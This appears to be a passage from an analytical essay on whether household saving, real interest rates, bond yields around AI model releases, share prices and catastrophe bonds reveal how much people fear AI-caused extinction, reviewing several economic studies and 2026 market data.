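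People who were less sure of their chance of survival saved less, even after Daminato and Gemmo controlled for health, numeracy, experience of death, and attitudes to risk. The link was clear among people who dislike unknown odds, and weak or absent among the rest. This uncertainty explained more of the differences in saving than the chance of survival itself did.

If this also holds for extinction, two people who both think the probability is 5% could save different amounts because one is confident in that figure and the other thinks it could as easily be 1% or 20%. A researcher who looked only at their savings would conclude that the unsure person thought extinction was more likely. Very few people can be confident about such a number. But the evidence concerns a person's own death, for which actuaries can supply good figures, and uncertainty about extinction may affect people differently.

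### Workers who fear for their jobs

Recent research on AI and household saving is mostly about unemployment. A worker who expects to lose her job in two years has a reason to save more now. Economists call this precautionary saving, and two studies of it found opposite results.

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses US surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings over the following year rose from 11% to 21%. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely to expect this than those who didn't, after controlling for income, recent saving and other characteristics.

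If workers worried about AI were saving as a precaution, they would expect to save more, not less. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that these workers may already be in financial trouble, or expect to be soon. The rest of their results fit this explanation. Of the workers who could afford less in 2025 than the year before, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had held up. When the researchers accounted for this change in purchasing power, the apparent effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. The survey also included few worried workers, since it covers about 1,300 household heads and only about 10% of respondents in 2025 feared for their own jobs.

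The brief counts as saving only money that people plan to save "rather than invest or spend". A worker who moves her monthly savings into shares, perhaps hoping to own more of an economy run by AI, would therefore appear to be saving less, although she is putting just as much aside.

In Luxembourg, workers who saw more risk from AI and other new technology saved more. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi measured saving by contributions to voluntary pension plans and found that the effect came mainly from the kinds of workers who usually have less stable jobs. They used instrumental variables to separate cause from correlation, so the result depends on the assumption that these variables affect saving only by changing how much risk workers see.

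Both studies may be right. One asked about plans for the next twelve months and the other about pension contributions, which people usually can't withdraw until they are old. A worried worker might empty her savings account while still paying into her pension. Or a worker in Luxembourg might be able to afford precautions that an American with rising bills can't. The pension result suggests that these workers expected to reach retirement, but Lee and colleagues studied fear of being replaced at work, which people can have whatever they believe about extinction.

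### One saving rate, many beliefs

The example with a later income shows how these motives get mixed up. Each person in the next table earns 100 now and expects the later income shown, provided humanity survives.

| What the person expects from AI | Chance of survival | Later income | Saving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 80 | 10 |
| Lower pay | 100% | 71 | 14.5 |
| Possible extinction | 90% | 80 | 5.3 |
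| Possible extinction, and lower pay otherwise | 90% | 71 | 10 |
| Higher pay | 100% | 89.5 | 5.3 |

The person who expects nothing from AI saves as much as the person who fears both extinction and a pay cut. The person who fears only extinction saves as much as an optimist who expects a pay rise of about 12%. In each pair, nobody could tell from savings alone who fears extinction. National saving rates have the same problem, because fear of extinction and fear of unemployment could rise together and leave the total unchanged.

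Stories of AI researchers who have stopped saving for retirement are hard to interpret for the same reason. They are anecdotes, and journalists have little reason to write about researchers who still save. Someone may also stop saving without being nearly certain of extinction. In the example with a later income of 80, saving reaches zero at a 20% chance of extinction. A researcher who expects AI to make her company's shares extremely valuable might stop saving even if she thinks the chance of extinction is 0%.

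A useful survey would ask the same people for their probability of extinction, the income they expect if it doesn't happen, whether they want to leave a bequest, and how much they save. Neither of the studies of worried workers did this. Russett and Slemrod came closest, but they studied nuclear war rather than AI. The survey would also have to be large. If one group puts extinction at 5% and another at 10%, the simplest version of the example implies that their average saving rates differ by about 1.35 points. If individual rates typically vary by 20 points around the average, a researcher would need roughly 3,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

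A cheaper method would be to ask people how much more they would save if they knew that humanity would survive the next thirty years. Someone who expects to be rich, or who has no money to spare, should answer "no more than now", while someone who has cut back for fear of extinction should say they would save more. The answers would separate that fear from other reasons for not saving, although people are often wrong about what they would do in imaginary situations.

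## Interest rates and other asset prices

One household's beliefs are hard to infer from its savings, but interest rates depend on everyone's saving and borrowing. If enough people stopped saving because they expected the world to end, borrowers would compete for the remaining money and rates would rise. In a January 2023 forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to work out whether traders expect AI to transform or end the world. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so the economists concluded that either such AI is a long way off or traders are badly wrong.

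Interest rates are much more useful for ruling out a widespread belief in imminent catastrophe than for measuring a moderate fear of it. A perceived 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would raise rates by about 0.07 percentage points, which is less than they can move in an ordinary week.

### Why both doom and growth raise the rate

Suppose a woman lends $100 for a year, and ignore inflation, so that r is the real interest rate. She has three reasons to want more than $100 back. She is impatient and prefers a pleasure today to the same pleasure next year, at a rate ρ. Humanity may go extinct during the year, with probability δ (the annual hazard), and then the repayment is worthless. She may also expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to her. If her spending grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls at a rate γg, where γ measures how strongly she prefers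 even spending to uneven spending. She is willing to lend only if the interest makes up for all three:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

At a lower rate, people would rather spend their money or borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer a higher rate. Chow and colleagues include δ in the impatience term, but its effect is easier to see if we keep it separate.

With 1% impatience, 2% growth, γ = 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Adding the 1.05% annual hazard implied by Hubinger's floor raises it to about 4%. Without that hazard, but with growth of 30% a year, which some economists think could happen if AI did all human work, the rate is 31%. No real rate in their data exceeded 5%.

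They therefore treat the interest rate as a measure of expected AI progress in general, since people have less reason to save whether they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Which outcome traders expected didn't matter for their question, which was when powerful AI will arrive, but it matters a great deal for measuring belief in extinction.

### The evidence from bonds

The best measure of a long-term real rate is the yield on an inflation-linked government bond, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The 30-year US yield averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, which returns about 30 pence of purchasing power for each pound invested. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and giving it a low probability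 over the next 30 to 50.

They also checked whether real rates follow growth, as the equation requires. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are fewer independent observations than the graphs appear to show. The post later became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which adds professional forecasts of growth and inflation from up to 89 countries. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. For yields on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, the difference was only 0.2 points.

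Expected growth explained 21–27% of the variation in the first comparison and 1% in the second. When the economists compared changes over time instead of levels, it explained at most 10%. The November 2023 draft is also meant to include evidence from patents that growth expectations *cause* higher rates, but that part is marked "In progress".

The equation fits past data poorly. It can produce Britain's −2.4% rate only if people prefer the future to the present or expect to become poorer. Other forces, such as an ageing population that wants to save for retirement, must have a large effect. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would affect rates far more than these other forces do. That is reasonable, because they estimate that a one-point rise in expected growth raises the rate by about 0.5 points on average, so going from 2% growth to 30% would still add roughly 15 points.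 But the reply doesn't work for a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, because its effect on rates would be so small that almost any other force could hide it.

Chow and colleagues found "essentially zero existing empirical evidence on real rates and existential risks", so they turned to studies of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available. In another study in Malawi, people who learned that they had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

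These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But they are about individuals, who can still leave money to heirs, and the surveys on the fear of nuclear war measured saving and not interest rates. (The 2023 paper at one point has the fearful saving *more*, evidently a slip, since the forum post has it the right way round.)

### How much fear would show up in the rate?

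In the equation, each percentage point of annual hazard adds one percentage point to the real interest rate. Earlier estimates convert as follows if the hazard is constant.

| Belief | Added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters in 2022, for AI) | 0.005 points |
| 5% by 2100 | 0.07 points |
| 25% by 2100 (Summit on Existential Security, including disempowerment) | 0.38 points |
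| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's floor) | 1.05 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.9 points |

If lenders generally believed the last row, rates would be higher than any Chow and colleagues found in their data. Hubinger's floor would be noticeable if it appeared suddenly, but the 5% would not. According to a German market report, *US-Anleihen* (2026), the data provider Trading Economics gave the ten-year real yield as 2.80% in a headline and 2.78% in the table below it. That difference of 0.02 percentage points is four times the effect of the superforecasters' estimate.

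We also can't find δ by subtracting the other terms, because nobody knows them accurately enough. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5. With 2% growth, γg could then be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points.

The equation can give a rough upper limit on δ. If the real rate is 1.6%, and neither impatience nor growth is negative, then δ can't be above 1.6% a year, which is a 38% chance of extinction over thirty years. If people also expect their spending to grow by 1% a year and γ is 1, the limit falls to 0.6% a year, or about 16% over thirty years. Rates at the end of 2022 were therefore evidence against a general belief that humanity would probably be gone by the 2050s. They were compatible with Hinton's 10% over thirty years, the 5% from Grace's surveys, and zero.

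The timing of the danger matters too, because a bond's yield reflects the average hazard over its life. A 10% risk over the next ten years, with none after that, adds 1.05 percentage points to a ten-year yield but only 0.35 to a 30-year yield. The superforecasters of 2022 placed more than nine-tenths of their risk from AI after 2050, when most of today's bonds will have been repaid, so even perfectly accurate bond prices would barely reflect that risk.

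### Disasters that leave survivors

So far I have assumed that the disaster kills everyone. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors pushes the interest rate down instead. Someone who fears losing half her income, but not her life, has more reason to own a safe bond, because it would still pay her when she most needed the money.

With γ = 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to a person whose spending has halved. A 1% annual chance of a disaster that halves everyone's spending therefore lowers the real rate by about one percentage point, which cancels out the effect of a 1% annual chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the dollar is worth four times as much, and the rate falls by about three points.

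Chow and colleagues draw this distinction, but it makes the interest rate very hard to interpret as a measure of fear. A trader who thinks AI could kill everyone probably also thinks, as LEAP's experts do, that it could do terrible damage without killing everyone. Together, these fears may leave the rate unchanged or even lower it. Fear of disempowerment could move the rate in either direction. Bonds might offer some protection if machines took control of the world but governments kept paying their debts, but they would be as worthless as after extinction if property rights disappeared.

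Ordinary uncertainty about growth has the same effect as fear of a survivable disaster, because it also leads to precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues give a version of the equation for this case. If v is the variance of annual growth,

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v.

With γ = 2 and growth that typically varies by two percentage points from year to year, the last term is 0.08 points. If AI makes growth less predictable, so that it typically varies by ten points, the term is 2 points, which is enough to hide a hazard nearly twice the one implied by Hubinger's floor.

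### Would growth really raise rates?

In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which Marginal Revolution reposted, Nicholas Decker doubts that people who expect an AI boom would save less. He points out that growth gives us better things as well as more things. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI will let us buy things we would love but can't get at any price now, such as a cure for ageing, a dollar will be worth more to us later. We would therefore save more now, and interest rates would fall.

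Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They accept that envy could too, because if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. But they note that in both cases the expectation of extinction would still raise the rate. If new goods only cancelled the effect of growth, a high rate would be easier to interpret as a sign of that expectation, because its main rival explanation would be gone. But Decker thinks the boom could push rates down, which could hide the effect of a fear of extinction.

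The forum post argues that the rate would rise even if only a Silicon Valley elite expected to become extremely rich from AI, because asset prices depend more on the rich than on the poor. It also argues that the economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has since built two models that show how much this depends on the details. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), AI takes over human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of those wages depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to build up wealth beforehand, even if their capital earns little in the meantime. Lending capital to another household weakens the lender's position in the race, so lenders demand a high interest rate. When shares are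 proportional to wealth, one-year real rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

In the other model, from a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The new wealth goes to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI is about to reduce, so they want to save more, which pushes the rate down.

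Both models assume that people expect transformative AI, but the first implies an interest rate far above anything in recent experience and the second implies one close to zero. The low rates of 2022 were strong evidence against the world the first model describes, but were consistent with the second. Belief in extinction is hard to measure from interest rates because AI's effect on growth and inequality can move the rate by many percentage points in either direction, while most expert estimates of extinction risk would move it by less than one.

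### Can a worried trader correct the price?

Chow and colleagues relied on the idea that markets usually combine information well, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit from it. They estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, "easily $1 trillion" could be made in the US government bond market alone. A reader who disagreed with the market could borrow cheaply and spend the money, or bet that real rates would rise.

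Suppose a trader thinks extinction risk should add one point to the 30-year real rate, currently 1.6%. She can borrow a 30-year bond and sell it, hoping to buy it back later for less. If the rate rises by a point, a bond that pays only at maturity loses about a quarter of its value, and she keeps the difference. But, as with a bet on extinction, she profits only if other traders adopt her view while there is still time to spend the money.

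A trader who expects a boom can more easily profit from that belief, since she will be alive afterwards. The market-efficiency argument is therefore stronger for growth than for extinction. Traders may also have hardly thought about extinction, in which case prices don't reflect δ, whatever they would say in a survey. For example, a researcher who answers 5% in a survey by Grace's team may never think of that number when choosing a pension fund.

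Not many people can borrow large sums to spend either, as Colbourn found when he tried to get a mortgage.

Some people who expect extinction may plan only for the worlds in which they survive, just as a card player who can win only if the last card is an ace should play as if it will be one. These people will go on saving, and δ drops out of the equation. The studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease suggest that most people don't think this way about their own deaths. Extinction may be different, because people can do little about a gene, but someone who fears AI may want savings to support her while she tries to prevent the catastrophe.

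### Real rates at the end of 2026

Anyone who bet in January 2023 that long-term real rates would rise has done well. According to *US-Anleihen*, real yields on 23 November 2026 were 2.58% on five-year American bonds, 2.78% on ten-year bonds and 3.19% on 30-year bonds. The 30-year yield had doubled in four years. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the real yield at an auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November was 2.903%, up from 2.438% in July and the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

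The premise that long-term rates are low is therefore out of date, though they are still far below 31%. If the whole rise in the 30-year yield came from fear of extinction, traders would have raised their estimate of the annual risk by about 1.6 percentage points, which compounds to a 38% chance of extinction over thirty years. If it all came from expected growth and γ is 1, traders would now expect growth to be 1.6 points a year faster. Neither explanation is needed, because several more ordinary ones are available.

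Borrowing also raises interest rates, even if no saver expects to become rich or die soon, because a company that borrows to build a data centre competes with everyone else for savings. Real yields across major economies were already at their highest in over a decade in August, as Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, while AI companies and governments were selling more and more bonds. Big technology companies had issued over $300 billion of bonds by May. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that this had about the same effect as increasing the supply of long-term government bonds by more than 10%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*.

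Expected productivity may also affect interest rates. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that a long productivity surge was raising estimates of the interest rate the economy can sustain, even as workers' share of national income shrank. This effect is closer to what Chow and colleagues had in mind, but it seems recent. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

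In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames public deficits for driving up long-term yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen too if AI investment had been driving them up.

The same week is weak evidence about doom. Tighter rules should slow AI down, which would reduce both the expected boom and, if traders agree with LEAP's experts, the expected danger. Yields should have fallen for both reasons, but this was only one week, and other news could have pushed them up by the same amount.

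Central bank policy could also explain a change in interest rates. In late November, markets were pricing in a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate in December, because inflation was 3.8%. Slower forces can have even larger effects. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, attributes a fall of about five points in the underlying real rate of advanced economies over half a century to changes in the supply of capital and the demand for it. That is about 70 times the effect of a 5% chance of extinction by 2100.

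Yields across maturities don't suggest that traders see a special danger in the next few years. A ten-year yield of 2.78% and a 30-year yield of 3.19% imply a real rate of about 3.4% for the twenty years after 2036, higher than for the decade before. A danger concentrated in the next decade would tend to make the earlier rate higher instead. However, lenders usually want extra interest for tying up their money for longer, which could hide a small rise in near-term rates.

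### Yields around the release of new AI models

Researchers can study how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, instead of trying to explain their level. Pensions and deficits change little in a month, so they are less likely to distort the result. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

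Yields fell around AI model releases. If traders expected either existential catastrophe or an economic boom, a release that brought powerful AI closer should have raised yields. On average, some long-term yields dropped by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to start 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the models.

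Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated their calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, and 13% of the time for a window of 30. A stricter test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15%, so I would call the evidence suggestive.

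The result is clearer for releases that showed faster progress than expected. Andrews and Farboodi identified these using Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI, which moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell around the 17, a result that random dates matched only 0.7% of the time with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Leaving out any one, two or three releases doesn't change the direction of the pattern, but it sometimes makes the pattern statistically insignificant.

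People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reported an earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and answered its title question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because a product launch by a software company shouldn't otherwise move the price of government bonds. Both conclusions can be right, since traders seem to think AI matters for the whole economy but aren't reacting as they would if they mainly expected doom or abundance.

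In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, the annual chance of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the whole effect came from this chance, the reductions over 30 releases would add up to 2.93 points a year. That is hard to believe, since the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The chance would have had to rise again between releases. It would also be odd for traders to feel safer each time AI progressed faster than expected, when LEAP's experts think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

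Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction alone could explain the price movements around releases. They compared an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if only traders' beliefs about extinction changed, both prices would move by the same percentage and the ratio between them would stay the same. For bonds of about nine years or longer, the ratio did change around releases, so something else must have affected prices, possibly a fall in expected inflation. The test can't rule out that beliefs about extinction changed too.

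Several other explanations don't require any change in those beliefs. Good news about AI may enrich people who already save most of their income, and who then buy more bonds. It may reduce the expected wages of people who hold safe assets, as in Maresca's second model. Or it may make the American government look more likely to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these is right.

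### Shares, options and catastrophe bonds

Share prices are even harder than interest rates to interpret as evidence of beliefs about AI. Chow and colleagues point out that a high price for Nvidia can reflect only the chance that AI turns out well, since its shares would be worthless after extinction. Even if AI does turn out well, governments might seize the profits, or an unlisted company might make them. A boom would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. When Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to Nvidia and the S&P 500 index, they found little that they wouldn't also have found using random dates.

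We can't use the gap between shares and bonds either, because extinction would make both worthless. Differences between share prices can reveal beliefs only about disasters that would spare some companies. One study that Chow and colleagues review found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares of companies headquartered within range of the missiles fell further than others. Another concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that traders saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. But a trader who expected a war to destroy everything would have had no reason to sell.

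*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists other signs that traders expect AI to transform the economy. Share prices should vary more than usual, and companies that benefit from AI should outperform those it could replace. If traders expected AI to go badly, assets that people can enjoy now, such as a beach house, should gain value relative to factories. In May 2023, asset prices looked normal. The paper also calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with transformative AI arriving within 20 years. This is too strong, because in the basic equation a one-year rate depends only on what people expect over the next year, so it could stay low until shortly before the technology arrived. The argument needs something like the race for wealth in Maresca's first model.

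American inflation-linked bonds repay at least their original value even if consumer prices fall. If traders thought AI would make goods dramatically cheaper, they would pay extra for that guarantee, so the bonds' real yield would look lower than the true real rate and could hide an expected boom. The prices of options that pay out when consumer prices fall would show whether traders take this possibility seriously. The prices of options on share indices could show how much traders would pay for protection against a crash of 20%, 40% or 60%, although most of these options expire within a few years and none would be useful after extinction.

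A catastrophe bond would measure fear of an AI disaster more directly. Insurers already sell such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn extra interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. Suppose investors accepted an extra 0.5 percentage points of interest on a bond that would lose its entire value if AI killed at least a million people within a year. They would presumably put the chance of such a disaster at no more than about 0.5%. A series of these bonds, with thresholds from a thousand deaths to a hundred million, would be a real-money version of Scrooge McDuck's markets on deaths caused by AI.

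The price would still be a biased measure of belief. Investors want extra compensation for a bond that fails just when everything else they own is losing value, so the interest would overstate the chance they assign to the disaster. The bias would probably be worst for bonds tied to the highest death tolls, which are closest to extinction.
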